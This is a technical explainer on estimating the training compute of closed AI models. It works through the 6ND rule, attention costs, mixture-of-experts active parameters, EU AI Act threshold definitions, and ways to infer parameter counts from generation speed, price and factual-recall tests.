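# Estimating the training compute of AI models whose developers withhold the figures

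## What is being estimated and which method the evidence allows

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers use it to compare models and track the field's growth. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. Yet developers seldom publish the figure, so outsiders have to estimate it. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) reviewed the documentation of 41 open-weight language-model releases and found only two that met its standard for disclosing the compute of the final training run. Companies that sell access to closed models usually disclose even less.

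A language model is in effect a very long formula for predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. The adjustable numbers in the formula are its parameters, and large models have hundreds of billions or more. In the forward pass, the computer runs text through the formula to predict each next token. In the backward pass, it works back from the errors to find how a small change in each parameter would have improved the predictions. It then adjusts the parameters slightly. Pre-training repeats these steps over trillions of tokens. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training reinforces whatever led to success. Large developers run all this on thousands of specialised chips at once, often for months.

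Nearly all of the work in training a model consists of multiplications and additions, each of which is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token and a backward pass about 4, for a total of about 6. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs roughly 6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Counting FLOP has an advantage over counting dollars or chip-hours, because the same run takes the same number of FLOP on old chips as on new ones. Speed is measured separately, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Some papers count a multiplication and its accompanying addition as one operation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind the research institute's database of AI models, counts them as two, to match how chip makers state speeds. Mixing the two conventions puts an estimate off by a factor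 of 2.

### Where the count starts and stops

Training compute here means the FLOP spent on the final training run, which includes the pre-training and post-training that produced the released model but not earlier experiments. Other people define it differently, and the choice of definition can affect an estimate more than any arithmetic error.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define training compute more broadly for models that may pose systemic risk. As a general rule, the Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission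 excludes evaluations and safety testing, as well as failed experiments and other research that helps only through what the staff learn from it. It also excludes the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning, and the training of the parent model in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs.

Suppose the model with 100 billion parameters was trained partly on private synthetic text. A parent model with 400 billion parameters generated 5 trillion tokens, and the developer kept a tenth of them. Generating text needs only forward passes, so all 5 trillion tokens took 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The final training run used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under the legal threshold. Adding the compute for only the kept tokens brings the total to 9.4 × 10²⁴, still under the threshold. The Commission also requires developers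 to count the discarded tokens, which brings the total to 1.3 × 10²⁵, over the threshold. If the Commission also counted the parent's own training on 15 trillion tokens, the total would be 4.9 × 10²⁵, more than five times the figure for the final run.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) dispute the rule on synthetic data in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that other training runs could reuse. They argue that such text resembles human-written text, whose production nobody counts, and that an auditor can hardly tell which model wrote it. They acknowledge that the AI Act itself lists synthetic data generation among the things to count. Under their own test, a computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current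 state.

For some systems, generating the training data takes far more compute than updating the parameters. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, spent about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP searching for each move and only about 10¹¹ FLOP training on it. Counting only the parameter updates would miss more than 99% of the compute.

The narrower definition suits outsiders better, mainly because they almost never know how many samples a company threw away. Checking whether a model crosses the EU threshold requires adding back the compute used to generate synthetic data. A later section shows how to do that and how to handle reinforcement learning.

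Published figures need the same check. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report of a small language model, plots several models by training compute but warns that the stages counted differ between models. The figure for its own model excludes reinforcement learning, and the figure for MiniCPM5 2B covers only a trillion tokens from the middle of training. How much these omissions matter depends on the model. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 235,000 chip-hours for pre-training and only 4,000 for fine-tuning and alignment, while Erben and colleagues put post-training at roughly 20% of the compute budget of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

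### The routes to a number

An estimator can count operations, work from the number of chips and the training time, convert a reported cost, or infer compute from benchmark scores. An estimator can also use a developer's relative claim, such as "ten times the previous model", if there is a compute figure for the other model.

The table gives errors as factors, so a factor of 3 means that the estimate lies between a third of the true value and three times it. The errors for the two direct routes follow Epoch AI's confidence classes, which are 90% ranges. Epoch uses a factor of 3 when developers reported the details or when only utilization is missing, which is the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. It uses 10 when more is ambiguous, and 31 when the estimator has little beyond plausible ranges for the main inputs. The cost entry is only a rough guide because it is based on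 a single case.

| Route | Inputs needed | What is usually public | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation count | Parameters active for each token; training tokens | Often both for open models; rarely either for closed ones | Factor of 3 or better if reported; up to about 30 if guessed |
| Chips and time | Number and type of chips; length of the run; utilization | Sometimes the chips, less often the time, rarely utilization | Factor of 3 if only utilization is missing; up to about 30 if chips and time are guesses |
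| Cost | Dollars spent on the run; price per chip-hour; chip speed; utilization | At most an executive's remark | About a factor of 3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in Epoch AI's estimate |
| Benchmark scores | Scores on several tests; comparable models of known compute | Scores, nearly always | Factor of 2.2 on average in Epoch AI's checks, 5 at the bad end; unsuited to reasoning models |
| Relative claim | The multiple; the other model's compute | An occasional remark at a launch or in an interview | The other model's error, plus doubt about what the multiple measures |

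When both direct methods are possible, Epoch AI prefers counting operations to calculating from hardware. The hardware calculation multiplies chips, seconds, peak speed and utilization, and the estimator usually has to assume the utilization. Epoch gives 30–50% as typical for large runs, so that assumption alone can change the estimate by two thirds. Some runs also fall outside that range. The EngGPT2 developers used 21% for pre-training. *Thomson* (2026) applied stage-by-stage utilization values measured on a smaller model and got 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP for its large one, 2.2 times what a flat 30% would have given. One of its stages ran at a reported 85%, which is so high that it may not measure the same quantity as the other utilization figures.

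Still, the preference is mild. Across 23 models that allowed both calculations, Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommend the hardware method to regulators because it works for any training technique and reveals less about a model's design. The choice seldom arises for closed models, because developers keep parameter and token counts private, while a cluster of 100,000 chips is hard to hide.

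### Choosing a route

A workable procedure is short:

1. Write down every figure and remark about the model's size, data, chips, training time, cost and scores, with who said it and when.
2. Mark each as reported (the developer stated it), leaked (it reached the public second-hand) or guessed (nobody has stated it, and the estimator infers it from other models or from hardware).
3. Take the route with the fewest guessed inputs. If parameters and tokens are both reported, count operations. If the chips and the dates are better known, use those. Fall back on cost or a relative claim when that is all the developer has let slip, and on benchmark scores when there is nothing else.
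4. Run another route as a check, but only if it rests on different evidence.

GPT-4 is the standard example of a leaked case. Epoch's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP depends on second-hand reports of the hardware and the training time. Anthropic's Mythos is an example of a guessed case. In a discussion of the forum post *My picture of the present in AI*, one contributor used the memory of the chips that might serve the model to estimate perhaps 10 trillion parameters in total, with about 800 billion active for each token. The reasoning is sensible, but an operation count based on it would depend on the contributor's assumptions about which chips Anthropic planned to use.

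### Which closed models have an estimate

The fullest public list is Epoch AI's table of models above 10²⁵ FLOP. In late November 2026 it held 33 models, open and closed. These are some of the closed ones:

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Chips and time |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
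| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Cost |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Comparison with other models |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores and hardware |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Chips, time and company statements |

Eight of the 33 models have no figure, only a judgment that they probably passed 10²⁵ FLOP. They include o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are reasoning models that use extra compute while answering. Their scores therefore no longer track training compute in the usual way. The newest entries date from mid-2025. A separate Epoch AI summary lists Grok 4, a 2025 model, as having the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

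As of late November, there appears to be no published training compute estimate with a worked method for any closed frontier model released in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the computing capacity of whole companies, which limits what any one model could have used but does not show how much it used. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, mentions 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and attaches it to "probably Mythos 5", which it presents as a guess.

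GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, comes closest to allowing a proper estimate. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* gives a figure of 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, and Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) adds a duration of 90 to 120 days without naming a source. If the chips were B200s, with the peak speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that the Thomson developers use, then 30–50% utilization gives between 5 × 10²⁶ and 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The real uncertainty is wider, because this range assumes that the reported duration is correct and that every chip worked on the final run throughout. Infobae's cost figure of $500 million to $1 billion cannot confirm the chip count or the duration, because it was calculated from both, at a price of $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour.

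## Counting operations from parameters and training tokens

Some developers publish both the size of a model and the number of tokens they trained it on. An outsider can then estimate the training compute with one multiplication, the 6ND rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of active parameters, those used to process one token, and D is the number of training tokens. The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which used it to study how language models improve as they grow. It leaves out some operations, which usually matters little, but it gives a badly wrong estimate if N or D counts the wrong thing. For closed models, an estimator has to work out N and D first, which the next two sections cover.

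### Where the six comes from

Almost all large language models are Transformers, networks built as a stack of similar layers. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width. Every layer multiplies this list by several matrices, which are tables of parameters. To get one output number, the computer multiplies each input number by a separate parameter and adds the products. A matrix with 4 inputs and 3 outputs has 12 parameters and takes 12 multiplications and 9 additions. With thousands of inputs, there are nearly as many additions as multiplications, so each parameter requires about 2 FLOP per token.

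Chips usually carry out the multiplication and the addition in a single instruction called a fused multiply-add. It counts as two FLOP, which is also how chip makers count it when they state a chip's speed. Nvidia's H100 has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, or about 495 trillion fused multiply-adds per second. An estimator who counts each as one operation gets 3ND instead of 6ND, and dividing 3ND by the chip's stated speed makes the run look half as long as it was. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some profilers, the software tools that count a program's operations, count a fused multiply-add as one operation.

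The backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass because it needs two multiplications for each parameter matrix instead of one. One combines the error signal with the layer's inputs to find how each parameter should change. The other carries the error signal back through the matrix so that the previous layer can make the same calculation. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives both in matrix form. If the forward pass computes C = AB, where A holds the inputs and B the parameters, and G is the derivative of the error with respect to C, then the backward pass computes AᵀG and GBᵀ. Each of these takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the same as the forward pass, so the two passes together take 6.

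Updating the parameters takes only a few more operations per parameter and happens once per batch. A batch for a large model can hold millions of tokens, so Epoch AI leaves this step out.

A model starts by looking up each token's list of numbers in an embedding table, which takes no arithmetic. It ends with an output layer that multiplies the final list by a matrix to score every token in the vocabulary, which takes the full 6 FLOP per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues excluded both from N, and *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) still does. With a vocabulary of 128,000 and a width of 8,192, the table and the matrix each have about a billion parameters, which hardly matters in a model with 70 billion. In a model with one billion parameters, the same vocabulary and a width of 2,048, each would hold about a quarter of the total. For small models, it is best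 to include the output layer in N and leave out the embedding table. If the model uses one table for both jobs, it should be counted once.

Kaplan's group and a later group at DeepMind reached different conclusions about how large a model to train with a given amount of compute. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues) traces the disagreement to three causes, one of which was how the groups counted the last layer's compute.

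### Adding attention

Transformers also perform some operations that involve no parameters. In a step called attention, the model compares each token with other tokens in the text and mixes in information from the relevant ones. The number of these operations depends on the sequence length, the number of tokens the model processes together, so the 6ND rule doesn't count them.

Call the number of layers L, the width w and the sequence length T. Comparing one token with T others means multiplying T pairs of lists, each w numbers long, and adding up the products. That takes 2wT FLOP. Mixing in the information means adding up T lists, each with its own weight, which takes another 2wT. The forward pass therefore costs 4wT per layer and the backward pass twice that, so across all layers:

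attention per token ≈ 12 × L × w × T

This counts a comparison between every pair of tokens. But a language model predicts each token only from earlier ones, which on average make up half the sequence. Efficient software skips most of the other comparisons, which reduces the count to about 6 × L × w × T. Kaplan and colleagues use the half count, while *How To Scale Your Model* and the blog post *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) use the full one. The examples below use the half count because it is closer to the computation the model needs.

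Dividing the half count by 6N gives a quick check. Attention adds this fraction to the 6ND estimate:

L × w × T / N

If L and w are unknown, the usual proportions of a Transformer simplify the check further. In the standard design, each layer has four attention matrices with w² parameters each and two larger matrices with 4w² each, so N is about 12 × L × w². The number of layers then cancels, and the fraction becomes T / (12w), or T / (6w) with the full count. Many newer models have three of the larger matrices, which makes the fractions T / (16w) and T / (8w).

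For a model of the newer design with a width of 8,192, attention adds the following:

| Sequence length | Added to 6ND, half count | Added to 6ND, full count |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 3% | 6% |
| 8,192 | 6% | 13% |
| 32,768 | 25% | 50% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 200% |
| 1,048,576 | 800% | 1,600% |

An estimator can usually ignore attention if the training sequences were no longer, in tokens, than the model's width. In a model of normal proportions, this leaves out 6% to 17% of the operations, depending on the model's design and the counting convention.

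T should be the average sequence length in training, which may be far below the context window that a company advertises. Developers often train mostly on short sequences and add a brief phase of long ones at the end. Some models use attention in only a few of their layers, and for these L should include only the attention layers. NVIDIA's *flops utils*, a set of functions for counting operations, has separate formulas for the company's Nemotron models, which combine attention with Mamba layers. A Mamba layer's compute per token does not grow with the length of the text.

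### The Commission's test for ignoring attention

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines offer the 6ND rule as an approximation for some large dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. A footnote defines a model as large if it has far more parameters than one-twelfth of its context length in tokens. The Commission reasons that attention then adds negligible compute.

This test is wrong. The derivation above does give the factor of one twelfth, but T/12 should be compared with the model's width, not its total parameter count. Kaplan and colleagues, whose paper the guidelines cite for the formula, also use the width. For a context of 131,072 tokens, T/12 is about 10,900. Many models have a smaller width than that, but every modern language model has many thousands of times more parameters, so they would all pass a test based on total parameters.

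A model with one billion parameters and a width of 2,048, trained entirely on sequences of 131,072 tokens, exceeds the footnote's threshold by a factor of about 90,000. Yet attention adds 131,072 / (12 × 2,048), or 5.3, times the 6ND estimate, so the true compute is more than six times that estimate.

Replacing parameters with width would fix most of the problem, but the width has to be well above T/12, because at exactly T/12 attention doubles the compute. The Commission asks developers for estimates within 30%, and attention adds no more than that if the width is at least T/3.6, or T/1.8 with the full count. The mistake probably does little harm while developers do most of their training on short sequences, but the developer of a small model with a long context might follow the footnote and report far too little compute.

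### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a good test of the simple rule because it is a large dense model with published dimensions. Meta trained its 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Erben and colleagues compare this with a more detailed calculation that gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, about 7% more. Attention accounts for the difference. About 95% of the training used sequences of roughly 8,000 tokens, and the other 5% used sequences of 131,000. The cost of attention per token rises in proportion to the length, so what matters is the average:

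0.95 × 8,000 + 0.05 × 131,000 ≈ 14,000 tokens

The model has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. Attention therefore adds 126 × 16,384 × 14,000 / (4.05 × 10¹¹), or about 7%, which brings the total to 4.06 × 10²⁵. The full count would have given about 4.3 × 10²⁵, so Erben and colleagues appear to have used the half count for their figure.

The long sequences made up a twentieth of the training tokens but accounted for almost half of the attention operations. If Meta had used them throughout, the total would have been about 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the simple rule would have left out two fifths of them.

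Erben and colleagues recommend the simple rule in most cases, and a detailed count when a hardware-based estimate disagrees strongly with it. That seems right for closed models, because a 7% correction is tiny compared with the error in a guessed parameter count. But the correction is worth making for a model just under a legal threshold, or for one whose developer trained heavily on long documents.

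### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models have far more parameters than they use for any one token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The other experts are not used for that token in either the forward or the backward pass, so N in the 6ND rule is the number of active parameters. The total still determines how much memory the model needs. Developers like the design because it lets them make a model larger without increasing the compute per token.

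Developers often publish both total and active parameter counts. DatologyAI's *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026), which describes part of Trinity Large's training data, lists 400 billion total parameters and 13 billion active ones for the model. Applying the 6ND rule to the active parameters and 17 trillion training tokens gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using total parameters instead would give 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 31 times too high. This error always equals the ratio of total to active parameters, so it grows as developers build models that use a smaller share of their experts.

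If a developer gives only the total, the number of experts and the number used per token, an estimator can get close to the active count. Some parameters work on every token, mainly those in the attention matrices, the output layer and any experts that are always on. Call these S. Then:

active = S + (experts used / number of experts) × (total − S)

Dropping S, the parameters used for every token, and multiplying the total by the share of experts used underestimates the active count. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model released in late 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 8 of the 256 routed experts in a layer for each token, or 1 in 32. Dividing 671 billion by 32 gives 21 billion, but the published active count is 37 billion. Solving the formula for S gives about 16.5 billion, which is only 2.5% of the total but 45% of the active count.

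A guess at S can therefore change the estimate substantially. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and also uses 8 of 256 experts. About 51 billion parameters are active if S is 2% of the total, and about 80 billion if S is 5%. The experts contribute roughly 30 billion in both cases, so nearly all the difference comes from S.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives:

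6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 18 times the correct estimate. That would be six times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, when training took only about a third of the threshold.

Attention takes up a larger share of the work in DeepSeek-V3 than in Llama. A model splits attention among several heads, each of which compares tokens in its own way using a shorter list of numbers. Strictly, w in the attention formula is the number of heads times the length of each head's list, which equals the model's width in most models. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads with 128 numbers each, so its w is 16,384, although the model is only 7,168 wide.

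With 61 layers and sequences of 4,096 tokens, attention adds 61 × 16,384 × 4,096 / (3.7 × 10¹⁰), or 11%. DeepSeek's attention heads have extra dimensions that encode token order, which raise this to about 14% and the total to roughly 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same sequence length, attention would add only 2% in Llama 3.1 405B.

Attention therefore accounts for a larger share of operations when N is small. DeepSeek-V3 spends fewer operations per token on attention than Llama does, but its other operations per token are only about one-eleventh of Llama's. An estimator who put the total parameter count into the check would get 0.6% and wrongly conclude that attention did not matter.

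Some models, including DeepSeek-V3, also have extra layers trained to predict several tokens ahead, a method called multi-token prediction. Developers may leave these layers out of the published size because the model can answer without them, but their operations still count toward training compute. NVIDIA has one function for counting operations in DeepSeek-V3-style models and another for the multi-token-prediction layers of its own Nemotron-3 models. Including these layers usually raises an outside estimate by a few percent.

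### Parameters that cost more or less than six

Developers sometimes freeze part of a model, keeping its parameters fixed while they train the rest. This is common when they add images to an existing language model. A frozen parameter needs no calculation of how it should change, which saves 2 of the 6 FLOP. The error signal usually still has to pass through it to reach trainable layers nearer the input, so Erben and colleagues count 4 FLOP. If no layers nearer the input are being trained, the backward pass can stop before the frozen part, leaving only the 2 FLOP of the forward pass.

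For example, a developer might attach a new image network with 2 billion parameters to the input of a frozen language model with 70 billion, and train on a trillion tokens that pass through both. This training takes (4 × 70 billion + 6 × 2 billion) × 1 trillion = 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The plain 6ND rule would give 4.3 × 10²³. The total for the released model also includes the compute used earlier to train the language model it contains.

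An operation count should use 6 FLOP per parameter per token even when developers use recomputation, because the extra work only saves memory. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. How To Scale Your Model calculates that a model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192 would have to store about 84 terabytes of them for a batch of 4 million tokens. Developers therefore discard many of the results and calculate them again when needed. In the extreme case, this repeats the whole forward pass and raises the count to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. The European Commission also excludes recomputation.

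The rule underestimates compute for networks that reuse their parameters. Kaplan and colleagues also trained Universal Transformers, which pass the text through the same layers repeatedly. If a model runs its layers four times, their parameters count four times in N. Reuse matters much more in the convolutional networks common in image recognition, which slide small filters across an image. For example, 16 filters that each cover 5 × 5 pixels and 5 channels of data have 2,000 parameters in all. If the network applies them at 40,000 positions, the forward pass takes 2 × 2,000 × 40,000 = 160 million FLOP per image. Counting 2 FLOP per parameter would give only 4,000. Epoch AI avoids this error by counting connections, which includes every use of a parameter.

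Chips run faster with less precise numbers, but the Commission and Epoch AI both count a low-precision operation the same as any other. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for BitNet, an experimental design that replaces most multiplications with additions. They divide 6 by the ratio of the energy used for a normal multiplication and addition (7.66 picojoules) to the energy used for BitNet's equivalent (0.20 picojoules). The result reflects energy use, and BitNet's additions are still operations, so 0.16 does not belong in a FLOP count.

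### Repeated data, images and video

D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, including repeats. Three passes through a dataset of 5 trillion tokens make D 15 trillion. The Commission's guidelines include an extreme case, a language model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 164 passes through 61 billion tokens. That makes 10 trillion training tokens and about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Using the dataset's size as D would underestimate the compute by a factor of 164.

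If a technical report gives the batch size and the number of training steps, multiplying them is often safer than relying on the dataset's size, because the product already counts repeated data. The batch size's unit is important to check, since a batch of 2,000 sequences with 4,096 tokens each contains about 8 million tokens.

Most current language models handle images by cutting them into small squares and turning each square into a token. A 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 pixel squares becomes 4,096 tokens. Half a billion such images come to 2 trillion tokens, which would add a fifth to a run with 10 trillion tokens of text. An hour of video, at one frame per second and 256 tokens per frame, comes to more than 900,000 tokens. Many models compress images before the main network processes them, so the estimator needs the number of tokens after compression.

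The network that turns images into tokens has its own parameters, and an estimator should count its training separately. If a developer trained separate models for text and images and then joined them, the training compute is the sum of the compute used for each. If the developer trained everything together, one calculation covers it, as long as D includes all the tokens. When the structure is unclear, a hardware-based estimate may be easier. The Commission uses one for its example of an image generator with a billion parameters, and gets about 10²³ FLOP from 200,000 chip-hours.

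### Checking a published count

A developer's compute figure can simply be the result of applying the 6ND rule. DatologyAI reports 1.8 × 10²² FLOP for a model with 3 billion parameters and 4.8 × 10²² for one with 8 billion, both trained on a trillion tokens. These are exactly what the rule gives, so an outsider who reproduces them has checked the arithmetic but gained no independent evidence about the training runs.

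Layer-by-layer counts offer more chances for error than the simple rule, even though they look more rigorous. A worked example in Epoch AI's documentation puts the training compute of the original 2017 Transformer at 6.97 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. It uses 64 as the input size of each attention head, but every head takes in the model's full width, which the example itself gives as 1,024. Correcting this raises the total by about a third, to 9.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The simple rule takes far less work and comes closer to the corrected figure, giving 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP from 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens.

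The same documentation contains an error with a much larger effect. Its approximate formula for convolutional layers squares the height and width of the image instead of the width of the filter. Epoch AI's older article prints the correct formula in its table but uses the faulty one in its worked example, which has the 16 filters described above. The result is about 10¹² FLOP per image instead of 160 million, an error of a factor of 6,400. A layer-by-layer count can be checked by multiplying the network's parameters by 2 and by the number of times it uses each one. If the two results for the forward pass differ by more than the attention term can explain, one of them contains a mistake.

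## Estimating an undisclosed parameter count

Applying the 6ND rule to a closed model requires N, the number of active parameters. Most methods of inferring a model's size from outside give a different quantity, usually the total parameter count, in which case the estimator has to guess what share of the total is active.

| Method | What it recovers | What the estimator has to assume |
|---|---|---|
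| Generation speed | Something between active and total parameters | Number and type of chips, bytes per parameter, users per server |
| Price per token | Active parameters, roughly | Profit margin, chip price and efficiency |
| Factual recall | Total parameters | Training data and willingness to answer resemble those of open models |
| Output probabilities | The model's width only | Number of layers and experts |
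| Leaks and remarks | Usually the total | The speaker knew the figure and meant this model |

### Generation speed

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read every parameter involved from memory. An Nvidia H100 reads at most 3.35 trillion bytes per second and performs up to 989 trillion FLOP/s, so it can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Generating a token for a single user takes only 2 operations per parameter. The chip therefore spends most of its time waiting for memory, and the speed depends on how much it has to read:

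tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth / (parameters read × bytes per parameter)

The bandwidth here is the combined reading speed of all the chips that hold one copy of the model.

The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* gives a speed of 100 to 150 tokens per second for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Suppose OpenAI ran each copy on eight H100s at 60% of their peak bandwidth and stored each parameter in one byte. The chips would read 16 trillion bytes per second. At 125 tokens per second that is 129 billion bytes per token, which means 129 billion parameters. All of these inputs except the speed are guesses, and changing them one at a time gives:

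| Change to the assumptions | Parameters read per token |
|---|---|
| None | 129 billion |
| Two bytes per parameter | 64 billion |
| Half a byte per parameter | 257 billion |
| 16 chips | 257 billion |
| Speculative decoding, 2.5 tokens per pass | 322 billion |
| 32 users at once, each with 1 gigabyte of stored context | 97 billion |

The second and third rows show the effect of quantization, or storing parameters with fewer bits. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass, so the large model can be bigger at the same speed. The last row accounts for the stored results of earlier text, which the chips must also read. Combining the changes that lower the estimate gives 48 billion parameters, and combining those that raise it gives 1.3 trillion.

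Batching causes a further problem with mixture-of-experts models. Providers serve many users together so that the chips read each parameter once for the whole batch, but different users' tokens go to different experts. If every token uses 8 of 256 experts and the choices are independent, a batch of 64 tokens uses on average 1 − (31/32)⁶⁴, or 87%, of the experts. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, the chips would read about 585 billion parameters per pass, although only 37 billion are active for any one token. Speed on a busy server is therefore better evidence of a model's total parameter count than of its active count.

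### Price per token

Price has a more direct link to active parameters, because generating a token takes about 2 FLOP for each of them:

active parameters ≈ provider's cost per token × FLOP per dollar / 2

GPT-4o cost $10 per million tokens. An H100 that rents for $2 an hour and runs at 10% of its peak speed delivers about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. GPT-4o's price would have covered the compute for a model with 890 billion active parameters if OpenAI had made no profit, 445 billion with a 50% margin, or about 220 billion with a 75% margin.

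The efficiency matters as much as the margin and depends mainly on batching. Doubling it to 20% would double the estimate. Assuming 8-bit arithmetic would also double the estimate, because an H100 performs it about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. Speculative decoding can also raise the estimate if it produces more tokens per chip-hour.

Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* used speed and price to estimate that GPT-4o has about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. For Claude, Epoch AI assumed a large markup. It also considered that the model hardly slowed down with 100,000 tokens of context, presumably because this suggests that reading the parameters took much longer than reading the stored text. Epoch AI calls its figures for closed models "rather uncertain". The calculation above can reproduce the GPT-4o figure, but only because nobody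 outside OpenAI knows the margin, so an estimator can choose one that fits.

Old prices are also a poor guide to the size of new models. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. They attribute this to market forces and better hardware as well as more efficient algorithms, so a lower price need not mean a smaller model. It is safer to compare the closed model with an open one of known size that runs on similar hardware at the same time. The hardware assumptions then largely cancel, though the difference in profit margins remains.

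### Factual recall

Some researchers have tried to estimate parameter counts without relying on hardware, by testing how many facts a model has stored. A model can't derive the year an obscure university opened, so it has to store the answer in its parameters. In earlier experiments, models could store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, turned this into a test of 1,400 questions. Many ask for founding years or other details about little-known places and institutions. Others name a computer scientist and ask for their field and one piece of their work. Li sorted the questions into seven difficulty levels, using six models of increasing size. Each question belongs to the level of the first model that answered it correctly, and the hardest level contains the questions all six got wrong. A model's score is its average accuracy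 across the levels.

Li then fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. On this line, a tenfold increase in parameters corresponds to a score about 16 percentage points higher. The size estimate for a closed model is the parameter count at which the line matches the model's score, so every additional 5 points or so doubles the estimate.

To check the method, Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of the estimates were within a factor of 3. But some estimates were far off. The method put Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at 18 billion. Li's 90% range for a new model is a factor of 3.2 in either direction.

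The test has a clear advantage over ordinary benchmarks because newer open models score hardly any higher on Li's questions than older ones of the same size. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, scores at a fixed size rise by about 2 points a month, so a high score may only mean that a model is recent.

For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explain 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters 41%. This fits the idea that facts are spread across all the experts. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Benjamin and Lawrence, 2026) points out that part of the gap may come from the sample, because most of the active counts lay between 10 and 40 billion and so varied too little to explain much of the difference in scores. In the version of the paper that Benjamin and Lawrence examined, the median errors were much closer, at 1.49 for total parameters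 and 1.69 for active ones.

#### How the estimates depend on scoring

In the first version of his paper, Li estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence reran his code and got about 1.5 trillion, with a 90% range from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion.

Most of the difference came from how wrong answers were scored. Li's original scoring subtracted a point for each one, so a model that guessed often could score below zero on a difficulty level. According to the paper, these negative scores were kept, but the code replaced them with zero. This helped small models most, because they guess more. Without the replacement, scores fell from about 0.05 to −0.39 for models under a billion parameters, but only from 0.57 to 0.51 for the largest. The line through the scores became steeper, so a high score implied far fewer parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence also removed 131 questions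 that were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers, such as those about researchers who share a name.

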